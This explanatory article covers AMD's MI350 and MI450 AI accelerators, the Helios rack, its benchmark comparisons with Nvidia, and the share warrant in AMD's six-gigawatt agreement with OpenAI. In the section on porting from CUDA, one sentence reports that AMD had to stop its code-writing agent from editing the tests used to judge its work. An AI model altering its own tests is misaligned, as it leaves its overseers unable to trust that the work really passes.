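# AMD's MI350 to MI450 AI accelerators and the six-gigawatt agreement with OpenAI

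## What an AI accelerator is, and the MI350 series

The MI350 and MI400 series are two generations of data-center chips for artificial intelligence from AMD, an American chip designer and Nvidia's main rival in that market. AMD launched the MI350 series in June 2025. The MI400 series followed in 2026, and its best-known product, the MI455X, goes into a rack named Helios that links 72 of the chips. In October 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, signed an agreement that lets it buy six gigawatts of AMD's chips, beginning with the 2026 generation. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, in steps, as OpenAI meets set conditions.

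### Chips, memory and number formats

An accelerator is a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel. Training an AI model and running it afterwards (inference) both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and an accelerator can compute thousands of entries of the result at once. Most accelerators descend from graphics processing units, so the industry calls them GPUs. AMD sells its data-center GPUs under the name Instinct. The faster product in the MI350 series, the MI355X, has a peak rate of 10.1 petaflops (about ten quadrillion operations a second) in its fastest mode, according to AMD's product page.

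The processor reads the numbers it works on from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it in the same package. The size of this memory limits which models a GPU can hold. Its speed limits how fast the GPU can generate text, because the chip rereads the model's active weights for each new token (a word or part of one). The MI355X has 288 GB of HBM and can read it at 8 TB per second, so one pass over the full memory takes 36 milliseconds. A model that filled the memory and used all its weights every time could make at most about 28 passes a second, however fast the arithmetic. Operators compensate by serving many users with each pass.

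A chip can store each of a model's weights in 16 bits (FP16), eight (FP8) or four (FP4). Halving the bits halves the memory a model needs, and on the MI355X it also doubles the peak rate, from 2.5 petaflops in FP16 to 5 in FP8 and 10 in FP4. Using fewer bits also reduces precision. An FP4 number has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction, so it can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The variant that AMD's chip supports, MXFP4, makes this usable by grouping numbers in blocks of 32 and giving each block its own eight-bit multiplier, which raises the average storage to 4.25 bits per number.

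Large models need several GPUs. A scale-up domain is a set of GPUs linked so closely that they can share memory and work almost as one. For the MI355X, the domain is one server of eight GPUs with 2,304 GB of memory in total. Each GPU has a direct link to each of the other seven, and its seven links together carry 538 GB per second in each direction. A scale-out network, which uses Ethernet, joins many servers into a cluster. The network card that usually accompanies an MI355X carries 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second, less than a tenth of the scale-up rate. Engineers therefore try to keep the parts of a model that exchange the most data inside one domain.

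Programmers use this hardware through a software platform. Most AI developers write their code for Nvidia's platform, CUDA, and have done so since long before AMD was a serious option. AMD's counterpart, ROCm, is largely open source.

The largest buyers state their orders in gigawatts, meaning the electric power the equipment will draw. The number of chips in a gigawatt depends on which equipment is counted. SemiAnalysis, in *AMD Instinct MI355X*, puts the chip alone at 1,400 watts and the chip with its share of host processor, network cards and cooling at about 2,090 watts. A gigawatt is therefore roughly 714,000 chips by the first figure and 478,000 by the second. Six gigawatts of MI355X would be about 2.9 million chips by the second figure. This is only an indication of scale, because OpenAI's order begins with a later chip.

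### The construction of the MI355X

AMD assembles the MI355X from separate pieces of silicon, called dies or chiplets. Its white paper *Introducing AMD CDNA 4 Architecture* (CDNA 4 is the name of the design) describes eight compute dies stacked on two I/O dies, with eight stacks of HBM3E memory around them. Each stack holds 36 GB, for a total of 288 GB. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the compute dies on its recent N3P process. It makes the I/O dies on the older and cheaper N6 because they hold mostly cache memory and connections, which gain little from a finer process. The previous generation, the MI300X, had four I/O dies, which AMD merged into two larger ones so that data crosses fewer boundaries on its way to memory. Some early articles mistakenly gave the MI355X four.

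The MI350 series has fewer compute units than the MI300X. A compute unit is the block that does the arithmetic, and each compute die has 32 active ones, down from 38. Ramasamy Adaikkalavan, a design engineer at AMD, explained the choice at the ISSCC chip conference in February 2026. Tom's Hardware reported in *ISSCC 2026* (2026) that AMD redesigned the matrix hardware so that each unit does 8,192 FP8 operations per clock cycle instead of 4,096, in the same 110 square millimetres per die. Sixteen per cent fewer units, twice the work per unit in each cycle and a clock about 14% faster multiply out to 1.9 times the MI300X's peak FP8 throughput.

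Adaikkalavan also defended the number 32, on the grounds that a power of two makes it more likely that work divides evenly among the units. Software cuts a big multiplication into tiles and distributes them to the units. When the tiles do not divide evenly, some units sit idle in the last round. For example, twenty tiles on eight units take three rounds, and only four units have work in the third.

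To do this, AMD cut back hardware it judged less useful for AI. It halved peak matrix throughput for 64-bit numbers, which matter for scientific simulation, and removed hardware support for TF32, a format that some older training code relies on. Software has to emulate TF32 instead, which Meta later found to be a drawback.

The MI350X uses the same silicon as the MI355X, but it runs at 1,000 watts and 2.2 GHz with air cooling, while the MI355X runs at 1,400 watts and 2.4 GHz with liquid cooling. The MI355X uses 40% more power for only about 9% more peak speed per chip, but liquid cooling allows more chips in each rack. By AMD's figures, an air-cooled rack holds up to 64 MI350X chips, and a liquid-cooled rack with a 200-kilowatt supply holds 128 MI355X chips. The advantage of the air-cooled version for customers with existing AMD servers is that it fits into them.

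### A worked example: 400 billion parameters

The memory a model's weights need, in gigabytes, is the number of parameters in billions times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Nvidia's B200 is the natural comparison because it is of the same generation. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Meta and AMD, lists the B200's memory as 180 GB, while Tom's Hardware gives AMD's figure of 192 GB. Neither is enough for a model of 400 billion parameters, whose weights need 200 GB even at four bits per parameter.

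| Bits per weight | Size of weights | MI355X needed | B200 needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 800 GB | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 400 GB | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 200 GB | 1 | 2 |

At four bits the model fits on a single MI355X, so it needs no traffic between GPUs. MXFP4's block multipliers raise the model's size from 200 GB to about 213 GB, leaving some 75 GB for the KV cache. This cache is the model's working record of the text so far, and it grows in proportion to the text's length. In practice operators usually split a model over two, four or eight GPUs, so they tend to use four where the table lists three, and eight where it lists five.

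Otherwise the two designs are close. Zhang and colleagues list 2.3 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic for the MI350X and 2.25 for the B200, and 8 TB per second of memory bandwidth for both. Nvidia's links between GPUs in a server are faster, at 900 GB per second against 538, and they run through a switch, so a GPU can send at full speed to any one neighbour.

### Training at Meta

Peak figures assume that data always arrives in time. The fullest evidence of how MI350 chips perform in real use is Zhang and colleagues' 2026 account of production training. Meta has used AMD GPUs for inference since 2024 and now has hundreds of thousands of them for that work. Training is harder because many GPUs have to stay synchronized and constantly exchange results, and because researchers try far more training runs than anyone could tune by hand.

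The workloads were recommendation models, which predict what a user will click on. These models combine a neural network with huge lookup tables of users, items and places, and they involve thousands of different matrix sizes, many of them awkward. Meta trains them on tens of thousands of MI350X chips. The team ran ten production models, with 100 million to 3.6 trillion parameters, on equal numbers of MI350X and B200 chips (8 to 128), using the same batch size, which is the number of examples processed at a time. The MI350X reached 101.2% of the B200's throughput as a geometric mean, with individual results from 82% to 130%. The AMD chip was slower on six of the ten models, mostly by a little, but it was 14%, 21% and 30% faster on three others, which raised the average.

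Meta runs the MI350X at 1,000 watts but caps its B200s at 750, below the standard version's 1,000, so that air can cool them. The MI350X therefore matched a B200 that Meta had slowed down, and per watt of those limits it did only about 76% as much work. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia leads per watt, but argue that power is a small share of the cost of owning the machines and that the MI350X is cheaper overall. This is a good argument if the buyer is mainly short of money, but it is weaker if electricity is scarce, which matters for orders measured in gigawatts.

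But the equal batch sizes left AMD's extra memory unused. With larger batches, the AMD chip's speed on one model rose from 94% of the B200's to 110%, and on two others it rose by three or four percentage points. Extra memory can also save computation, because training reuses each layer's intermediate results, and a chip that cannot store them must compute them twice. In a test with a language model of 1.3 billion parameters, the MI350X could store all of these results and processed 96.4 examples a second, while the B200, which had to recompute, processed 71.5.

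Plain matrix multiplication took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on the MI350X as on the B200, partly because Nvidia's library handles irregular sizes better and partly because the MI350X lacks TF32 and has to emulate it with three 16-bit multiplications. This caused most of the deficit for the model at 82%. The chiplet design also slowed some code. When thousands of threads add to the same memory location, the eight compute dies must coordinate every addition, which could make the MI350X more than ten times slower. The engineers fixed this in most cases by summing within small groups first. AMD's library for communication between GPUs was half as fast as Nvidia's at first, but ended within 10 to 15% of it.

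Reliability also lagged at first. Training failures have more than halved from their peak and are "steadily converging" toward the rate of Meta's Nvidia fleet, which implies they are still higher. The worst fault was silent data corruption, in which flipped bits spoil a result without stopping the program. Meta wrote its own test, which caught more than twice as much of this corruption as the vendor's tool.

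This evidence includes little about language models. Zhang and colleagues have trained some on clusters of more than 2,000 MI350X, but are leaving the results for a later paper. In a small test, automatically generated code for a transformer, the architecture behind language models, still ran 30% slower than on the B200.

### Inference: AMD's figures and outside measurements

AMD's own results for language models are good, but most need qualification. In MLPerf, an industry benchmark to which vendors submit results, the MI355X produced 93,045 tokens a second on the model Llama 2 70B, 2.7 times as many as its predecessor, the MI325X. AMD also showed the MI355X finishing a fine-tuning run in 10.18 minutes, against 11.15 for Nvidia's GB200. Tom's Hardware pointed out that AMD's run used FP4 and Nvidia's used FP8, so the gap may reflect the number format as well as the chip. In March 2026, AMD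 wrote in *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* that the MI355X often equals or beats the GB300 NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 GPUs, when both run in the same operating modes.

Outside measurements suggest that the restriction to "the same operating modes" is important. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs an open benchmark called InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX) on both companies' hardware. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, February 2026) found the MI355X competitive with the B200 in FP8. Large AI labs, however, combine FP4 with two other techniques. They use separate groups of GPUs to read the prompt and write the answer, and they spread a model's specialised sub-networks over many GPUs. AMD's software handled each of the three tolerably alone but handled combinations of them badly, and Nvidia was far ahead when all three were used.

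By August the results were more mixed. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed 393 recorded coding-agent sessions, with long contexts and many turns, on several large open models. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the MI355X matched the B200 in performance per dollar when the B200 ran vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. Within days, on 21 August, improvements to vLLM put the B200 ahead on unchanged hardware, according to SemiAnalysis in *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* (2026).

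Larger memory also put the MI355X well ahead of Nvidia's B200 for a while in running Kimi K3. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters take 1,400 GB even at four bits. An MI355X server can easily hold that plus the working space it needs, but a B200 server can't. Nvidia's users had to spread the model over several servers, which until recently ruled out an important speed-up. In the first week, however, the MI355X was unusable for long conversations under standard vLLM.

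The GLM 5.3 results show most clearly how much software affects the comparison. When both companies' chips ran the open-source program SGLang, Nvidia was up to five times more cost-efficient at high speeds per user, a gap that AMD would not have closed even if its chips had been free. When the MI355X ran ATOM, AMD's own serving program, it beat even the GB300 rack on cost over part of the range. However, ATOM lacks features that most labs need and few run it in production, which limits what AMD can claim from its best scores. On Qwen3.5, under SGLang, Nvidia led by a factor of more than twenty at one speed setting.

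In July, the analyst firm Signal65 published a test more favourable to the MI355X, *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026). The MI355X led by 30% on GPT-OSS-120B, using ATOM, and by 27% on Qwen3-Next-80B. It trailed by 14% on Kimi-K2.6, except with many simultaneous users. Both leads were on much smaller models than those in AgentX, so the two sets of results probably measure different work rather than contradict each other.

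### The cost of leaving CUDA

AMD started far behind Nvidia. In *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), university researchers in Erlangen found that the older MI300X trained the small model Llama 3 8B at about half the speed of Nvidia's H200. Results like this gave ROCm its poor reputation, but they are weak evidence about the MI350 series.

Moving a program from CUDA begins with "hipification", the automatic translation of CUDA code into HIP, AMD's close equivalent. A compiler can translate the code while building the program, or a script can rewrite the source files first. The translated program usually works but often runs slowly. For example, Nvidia's GPUs handle threads in groups of 32 and the MI350 in groups of 64, so code written for groups of 32 can leave half of the hardware idle. At Meta, tuning and fuller use of the memory made one model 1.5 times as fast as its direct port.

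That tuning used to require scarce specialists, but AI coding agents can now do some of it. Meta's agents compile the translated code and fix errors until the build succeeds. Where AMD has no equivalent of an obscure CUDA library, they write a substitute. Other agents speed up the code by profiling it, matching the bottleneck to a list of known fixes, applying one, and checking that the results still agree. One attention routine ran half as fast as on the B200 until an agent cut its time from 32 to 14 milliseconds, making it 15 to 20% faster than on the B200. Across dozens of routines, the agents succeeded more than 80% of the time and cut development time by about a factor of ten.

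Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) give a similar account from outside AMD in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*. Tom Brown, head of compute at the AI company Anthropic, described using its model Claude over a weekend to get Anthropic's inference software running on AMD hardware. Shan and colleagues once put AMD's chance of catching Nvidia at zero. They now call it great if AMD meets certain conditions, one of which is giving its own programmers enough GPUs. Each programmer may direct dozens of AI agents, every agent needs hardware to test on, and AMD has less than a tenth of the stable capacity that Nvidia keeps for this purpose.

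Testing matters because some of the remaining faults reduce a model's accuracy without causing a crash. Shan and colleagues found that one configuration of the model DeepSeek-R1 on AMD hardware scored about 80% on a mathematics test, while every other configuration scored 94%, and that AMD had declined to prioritize a fix. Agents add another risk, since AMD had to stop its code-writing agent from editing the tests used to judge its work.

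Easier porting helps AMD compete with Nvidia, but it also helps other chipmakers compete with AMD, because a customer who can leave CUDA in weeks can leave ROCm just as quickly. Meta already uses the same agent system for its in-house chips, and Zhang and colleagues expect the method to extend to Google's and Amazon's chips with modest extra work.

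## The MI450 series and the Helios rack

OpenAI's order begins with the generation after the MI355X. AMD designed this generation to work in racks of 72 GPUs instead of servers of eight, and has used several overlapping names for it.

### Which chip is the MI450?

The "MI400 series" is AMD's whole 2026 family, which uses the CDNA 5 architecture. "MI450" was long the working name of its main product. Wccftech's *AMD Has Begun Sampling MI450 GPUs* quotes AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, still using that name for the GPUs going into Helios when AMD began sending samples to customers. The chip that AMD launched in that rack in July 2026 is the MI455X, which has 432 GB of memory.

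In November AMD added the MI450X. According to *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026), it has the same computing hardware and memory bandwidth as the MI455X, but only 288 GB of memory, in eight stacks instead of twelve. If these figures are right, each stack has to run 50% faster to match the MI455X's bandwidth. The MI450X is a cheaper option for models that don't need the extra memory, though AMD has not published a price. The MI400 family also includes the MI430X, a chip for scientific computing that AMD expects to deliver in 2027.

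The agreement with OpenAI refers to the "MI450 series", so it isn't clear which of these chips it covers. It almost certainly covers the MI455X. At the July launch, AMD (2026) described joint work to run OpenAI's models on that chip, and said that OpenAI expected to bring Helios racks online from the fourth quarter. The MI450X fits the name better and goes into the same rack, but AMD announced it thirteen months after the agreement, and apparently neither company has said publicly whether OpenAI can include it in the order. This could matter because the order is measured in gigawatts, and a rack of MI450X probably uses nearly as much power as a rack of MI455X but has a third less memory.

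### From the MI355X to the MI455X

At peak, the MI455X is four times as fast as the MI355X in FP4 and FP8, and twice as fast in 16-bit formats, because each compute unit does more in every cycle. AMD's white paper on CDNA 5 lists eight compute dies with 32 active units each and a 2.4 GHz clock, all unchanged from the MI355X.

AMD also redesigned the units to handle threads in groups of 32 instead of 64, as Nvidia's GPUs do. This removes one obstacle to porting CUDA code. Shan and colleagues call the chip's instruction set a clone of the one in Nvidia's Hopper generation. But CDNA 5 no longer supports groups of 64, so customers will have to revise code that they tuned for the MI350 series.

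The MI455X has twelve stacks of HBM4, while the MI355X has eight of the older HBM3E. Each stack still holds 36 GB, so capacity rises by half, from 288 to 432 GB. Bandwidth nearly triples, from 8 to 23.3 TB per second, because HBM4 doubles the width of each stack's connection to 2,048 bits and the chip has 50% more stacks. Together, these changes give it three times as many data wires, each running at about the same speed as before. Reading the full memory once takes 18.5 milliseconds instead of 36.

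TSMC makes the compute dies on its new N2 process and the other dies on N3. Each of the two large base dies has four compute dies on top and connects to six memory stacks, as described in Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*. The package contains 320 billion transistors, up from 185 billion. It is the largest TSMC has built with its CoWoS-L packaging technology, according to StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*.

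The base dies hold 192 MB of cache shared by all the compute dies. It replaces a small private cache on each compute die and a larger cache next to the memory. Some of Meta's code ran slowly on the MI350X because many threads were adding to the same memory location. These additions now happen in the shared cache instead of in the connections between dies.

The links between GPUs changed most. An MI355X can send 538 GB per second to the other GPUs in its server. An MI455X has 36 links that each carry 50 GB per second in each direction, so it can send 1,800 GB per second. AMD usually quotes 3.6 TB per second, which counts both directions. For traffic that leaves the rack, each GPU can have three 800-gigabit network cards instead of one 400-gigabit card, which raises the rate from 50 to 300 GB per second.

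### Why it helps to have 72 GPUs in one domain

Many of the largest language models are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. This keeps the arithmetic per token low, but all the experts still have to be in memory.

Consider an invented model with 8 trillion parameters, 60 layers and 288 experts in each layer. At four bits per parameter its weights take 4,000 GB. Eight MI355X have 2,304 GB and eight MI455X have 3,456 GB, so the model is too large for eight of either. If an operator spreads it over 72 GPUs, each holds four experts from every layer and about 56 GB of weights. For each new token, the GPUs then go through these steps in every layer:

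1. The GPU that handles the user's conversation runs a small router network, which picks, for example, eight of the 288 experts.
2. It sends the token's intermediate result, a list of perhaps 8,000 numbers, to the GPUs that hold those experts.
3. Those GPUs run the experts and send back lists of the same length.
4. The original GPU combines the eight results and begins the next layer.

The next layer can't begin until the last reply arrives, so each token waits for 120 transfers, two per layer. If each GPU serves 256 users at once, and each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back, each GPU sends about 49 MB per layer. At 1,800 GB per second, this takes 27 microseconds per layer, or 1.6 milliseconds for all 60 layers.

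If the same 72 chips were split among nine eight-chip servers, eight-ninths of the traffic would have to go over the scale-out network at 300 GB per second, and the transfers would take 8.7 milliseconds per token. With the MI355X's slower network card, they would take 52 milliseconds.

For comparison, an MI455X needs 2.4 milliseconds to read its 56 GB of weights. Within a single rack, the transfers take less time than this, but across nine servers the chips would spend most of each step waiting for the network. These figures assume peak speeds. Operators can overlap transfers with calculation, or send one copy of the data to each server instead of one to each expert, so the real gap may be smaller.

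AMD's own measurements are consistent with this. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, the MI455X was 4 to 34 times as fast as the MI355X, with the largest gains at high speeds per user, according to XPU.pub's *Ain't Too Proud*. Peak arithmetic throughput rose only fourfold, so most of the larger gains must come from memory, links or software.

### Inside the rack

A Helios rack has 18 compute trays and six switch trays. Each compute tray holds four MI455X GPUs, up to twelve network cards for traffic to other racks, and one AMD "Venice" server processor, which prepares data and schedules work for the GPUs. In total, the rack has 72 GPUs, 18 processors and 31 TB of HBM4.

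The GPUs communicate through UALink, a protocol that lets one GPU read and write another's memory directly. An industry consortium publishes the specification. Helios runs UALink over Ethernet, which AMD abbreviates to UALoE, so the rack can use ordinary Ethernet switch chips. It has twelve Broadcom Tomahawk 6 chips, a model that large cloud companies already use in their data-center networks. Every GPU has three links to each chip, so any two GPUs are one switch apart. If a switch fails, every GPU loses a twelfth of its bandwidth and the job continues.

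The cabinet follows Open Rack Wide, a standard AMD developed with Meta through the Open Compute Project, which Meta started in 2011 to share data-center designs. It is 1.2 metres wide, about twice the width of an ordinary rack. The trays are heavy and plug directly into copper cabling at the back. Inserting a switch tray takes about 690 pounds of force, so each has cam handles nearly as wide as the tray.

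AMD offers Helios as both a product and a reference design. Manufacturers such as HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro can sell their own versions, and large customers can change the processor, network cards or power supply. The figures here are for the reference design, so installed systems may differ.

### Comparison with Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack

Nvidia's current equivalent, the Vera Rubin NVL72, combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera CPUs. The table uses StorageReview's figures, with single-chip arithmetic rates multiplied by the number of chips in a rack.

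| Per rack, unless stated | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HBM4 capacity | 31.1 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory bandwidth (peak) | 1.68 PB/s | 1.58 PB/s |
| FP4 arithmetic (peak) | 2.9 exaflops | 2.5 exaflops |
| FP8 arithmetic (peak) | 1.45 exaflops | 1.26 exaflops |
| 16-bit arithmetic (peak) | 0.36 exaflops | 0.29 exaflops |
| Scale-up rate per GPU, each way (peak) | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
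| Scale-out rate per GPU (peak) | 2,400 Gb/s | 1,600 Gb/s |
| Cabinet | double width | single width |

AMD's clearest advantage over Nvidia is its 50% larger memory. Its 15% lead in FP4 speed is less certain, because the companies use different four-bit formats. Standard MXFP4 limits block multipliers to powers of two, while Nvidia's NVFP4 preserves more accuracy by using finer multipliers and blocks half as long. The MI455X can also use smaller blocks and finer multipliers, but AMD did not say which block size and multipliers it used in its speed measurement.

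That measurement came to about 20 petaflops, half of AMD's listed peak of 40, even though AMD chose the matrix shape that suits the chip best. Memory bandwidth came much closer to its peak, at 20 of 23.3 TB per second, as did link bandwidth, at 3.2 of 3.6 TB per second.

Nvidia has some advantages of its own. Each pair of Rubin GPUs shares a 1.8 TB per second link to its host processor, while each MI455X has only 256 GB per second. Rubin GPUs can also read from storage without going through the processor, which the MI455X can't. Because the Helios cabinet is twice as wide, Nvidia fits more GPUs into the same floor space.

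Most of AMD's evidence on actual performance needs qualification. At the launch, AMD estimated that Helios produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin on the model Kimi K2 Thinking. StorageReview puts the speed advantage at 10 to 15% per GPU, so roughly half the claimed gain depends on AMD's projection of rental prices. In November, AMD reported 21,333 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1 and claimed up to 30% more throughput than Nvidia's published MLPerf result for Vera Rubin. Peddie notes that AMD ran this test in its own laboratory and did not submit it to MLPerf. The test also measures total throughput regardless of how long each user waits.

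An MLPerf submission or an outside run of InferenceX would be much stronger evidence.

### A gigawatt in racks, GPUs and dollars

StorageReview puts the power draw of a Helios rack at 225 to 245 kilowatts, depending on the workload. AMD and the electrical company Schneider Electric planned for 246 kilowatts per rack in a joint data-center design, according to *Schneider Electric, AMD unveil Helios AI blueprint* (Fierce Network, 2026). At 246 kilowatts each, about 4,070 racks would draw one gigawatt, if that figure counts only the power used by the racks.

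A data center also uses power for cooling and loses some in its electrical equipment. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. For the Schneider design, ABI Research (2026) gives a modelled PUE of 1.121 to 1.137 at full load. If overhead adds 13%, each rack needs 278 kilowatts, and a gigawatt is enough for about 3,600 racks. Fierce Network puts the industry average PUE at about 1.5, which would reduce the number of racks to 2,710.

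Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, gives a price of $5 million to $5.5 million per Helios rack, or about $69,000 to $76,000 per GPU, including its share of the rest of the rack.

| What the gigawatt includes | Racks | GPUs | Cost of the racks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racks only | 4,070 | 293,000 | $20–22 billion |
| Racks plus 13% | 3,600 | 259,000 | $18–20 billion |
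| Racks plus 50% | 2,710 | 195,000 | $14–15 billion |

The true numbers are probably a little lower, because storage and the switches between racks also use power.

Su has said that each gigawatt is worth "double-digit billions" of dollars in revenue to AMD. All three rows are consistent with this, but it is a weak check because any amount from $10 billion to $99 billion would be. Even an earlier price of $3 million per rack, from the headline of TechRadar's *A secret AMD Christmas tree*, would give almost $11 billion with the 13% allowance. AMD's revenue will also be lower than the rack's price when another manufacturer builds and sells it.

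A gigawatt would run about 478,000 MI355X chips or 259,000 MI455X chips, but the MI455X chips would together have more than twice the peak FP4 throughput. A customer that orders in gigawatts over several years therefore gets more computing per gigawatt with each generation.

### From preview to delivery

AMD previewed Helios in June 2025. Converge Digest's *AMD Lays Out Full Stack Vision for AI Infrastructure* reported that AMD promised a rack of up to 72 GPUs in 2026, each with 432 GB of memory and 19.6 TB per second of bandwidth. The final chip has the promised memory capacity and 19% more bandwidth. AMD had never built a system like this, and had bought the server maker ZT Systems for $4.9 billion largely to get engineers with that experience.

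In February 2026, SemiAnalysis forecast a delay because of manufacturing problems. It expected samples and low-volume production in the second half of 2026, but mass production and the first tokens from working customer systems only by the second quarter of 2027. AMD denied this at once. Anush Elangovan, who runs its software development, wrote "On target for 2H 2026", according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*. Forrest Norrod, head of its data-center business, also dismissed rumours of overheating. He was "highly confident" of producing Helios in high volume in the second half of the year, according to The Next Platform's *AMD Says "Helios" Racks And MI400 Series GPUs On Track* (2026).

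Norrod's promise was the more useful of the two. Elangovan had also written of "shipments" in the second half, but HotHardware pointed out in *AMD Says Report Of Delayed Instinct MI455X AI Accelerator Launch* (2026) that this word can mean anything from early test chips to full volume. SemiAnalysis itself expected some chips to ship by then.

AMD launched Helios on 23 July 2026 and described it as "now in production", but Fierce Network still expected volume shipments in 2027, and ABI Research repeated the second-quarter date. On 3 November, however, Su told analysts that AMD had begun shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter, and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first Helios racks online (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). Customers were already running their latest models on these racks. Supermicro began shipping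 its own Helios systems in early November.

If Su's account is right, SemiAnalysis was wrong about the first working systems by at least two quarters. Its forecast for mass production is harder to judge, because AMD doesn't publish unit sales and reports GPU and server processor revenue together.

Most of the deliveries are still to come. AMD's customers plan to install roughly 3 gigawatts of its equipment in 2027. At the prices above and with the 13% allowance, that would be about 10,800 Helios racks, worth $54 billion to $59 billion. For comparison, AMD's whole data-center business had revenue of $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the 3 gigawatts may come from the successor MI500 series, which AMD plans to release the same year for a rack named Helios 500.

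## The OpenAI agreement and the share warrant

AMD and OpenAI announced their agreement on 6 October 2025. The best source for its terms is AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), filed with the US securities regulator that day with the full warrant attached. AMD did not attach the purchase agreement, so the prices, delivery dates and exact meaning of "gigawatt" in the contract are not public.

### One binding gigawatt

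According to the announcement, which OpenAI (2025) also published, OpenAI will deploy six gigawatts of AMD GPUs. But the filing describes a "binding commitment" only for the first gigawatt, which must come from the MI450 series. It gives six gigawatts as the amount OpenAI must buy to earn all of its shares. The unpublished contract could contain more obligations, such as minimum orders or cancellation fees, but AMD would have had good reason to tell its investors if OpenAI had firmly ordered the other five gigawatts.

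Purchases by OpenAI's affiliates and by third parties that the contract calls "Authorized Purchasers" also count toward the shares. A cloud company could presumably buy the racks and rent them to OpenAI, and OpenAI would still earn the shares.

The missing definition of a gigawatt also affects how many racks OpenAI must buy to earn its shares. If the contract counts only the racks' own power, and not cooling and electrical losses, OpenAI may have to buy up to 50% more racks for the same number of shares.

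### How the warrant works

A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price once the holder meets certain conditions. OpenAI's warrant covers 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, or $1.6 million in total. The warrant's text describes it as "a material inducement" for OpenAI to sign the purchase agreement and an incentive to buy large quantities under that agreement.

OpenAI earns the shares in blocks called tranches. Each tranche goes through these steps:

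1. Purchases reach the required amount. For the first tranche, AMD must have delivered the first gigawatt. For the last, OpenAI and its authorized purchasers must have bought all six.
2. AMD's shares reach the tranche's target price, which rises to $600 for the last one. The filing also mentions "stock performance thresholds" without explaining them. Once AMD's shares pass these tests too, the tranche vests.
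3. OpenAI meets further technical and commercial conditions, and the vested shares become exercisable.
4. OpenAI exercises its right. It can pay the one cent per share in cash or give up a few shares instead. With AMD at $600, exercising the whole warrant without cash would cost OpenAI 2,667 shares and leave it with 159,997,333.
5. AMD issues the shares within five business days, or after antitrust clearance if the law requires it.

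AMD blacked out the vesting schedule and the exercise conditions, so outsiders can't tell how many tranches there are, how large each one is, which target prices apply before the last, or how long the shares have to stay at a target. The required duration already matters because AMD's shares climbed above $600 during 2026, according to Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*. AMD may already have met the highest price target if a single day's trading is enough, but it probably hasn't if the contract requires an average over several months.

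The warrant expires on 5 October 2030. Any shares that are exercisable by then are exercised automatically, and OpenAI loses the rest, including shares that have vested but are not yet exercisable. The same happens earlier if AMD ends the purchase agreement for cause. Counting from mid-2026, OpenAI has to buy about 1.4 gigawatts a year to reach six before the warrant expires. For comparison, all of AMD's customers together plan to install roughly 3 gigawatts in 2027. However, the two companies can amend or waive any term by written agreement, so a missed milestone need not be final.

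Until OpenAI exercises the warrant, it has no votes and receives no dividends, although the number of shares it can buy rises if AMD pays a dividend. After exercising, it is an ordinary shareholder. The warrant does not give it a seat on AMD's board or restrict how it votes.

OpenAI needs AMD's consent to transfer the warrant outside its own corporate group. The main exception is that it may transfer the warrant to institutional investors if its lawyers warn that holding it could make OpenAI an "investment company", a category with its own regulations. OpenAI can sell the shares much more freely. It needs consent to sell to anyone on a list of restricted buyers, which AMD also blacked out, but not for ordinary stock-market sales in which it doesn't know who is buying. AMD has also agreed to register the shares for public sale on request, within limits, so OpenAI could turn them into cash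 soon after receiving them.

### Why 10% is really 8.9%

If AMD issued all 160 million shares under the warrant, OpenAI would own 8.9% of the enlarged company. AMD's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) gives 1,630,410,843 shares outstanding on 30 January 2026, and the new shares would raise the total to about 1,790 million. News reports in October 2025 put the potential stake at about 10%, which compares the new shares with the existing shares alone (9.8% on the January count).

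An investor who owns 1% of AMD today would own 0.91% if OpenAI earned all the shares in its warrant. Meta has a warrant of the same size. If both companies earned all their shares, they would together own 16.4% of AMD, and the investor would own 0.84%. These figures assume that AMD doesn't issue or buy back any other shares.

### What the warrant is worth

A right to buy a share for one cent is worth almost exactly the price of the share. At a share price of $600, the full warrant is worth $96 billion.

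Comparing this with AMD's revenue from the chips requires assuming that OpenAI receives the same number of shares, about 26.7 million, for each gigawatt. AMD's revenue per gigawatt is also uncertain. Rack prices suggest about $19 billion, while the low end of Lisa Su's "double-digit billions" is $10 billion. Meta's agreement supports the lower figure, since *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Reuters put it at up to $60 billion for six gigawatts. The table uses both revenue estimates. Its late-November share price comes from *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion* (Scott, 2026), which valued the AMD shares each company could receive at $72.6 billion.

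| AMD share price | Full warrant | Per gigawatt | Share of $19 billion revenue | Share of $10 billion revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
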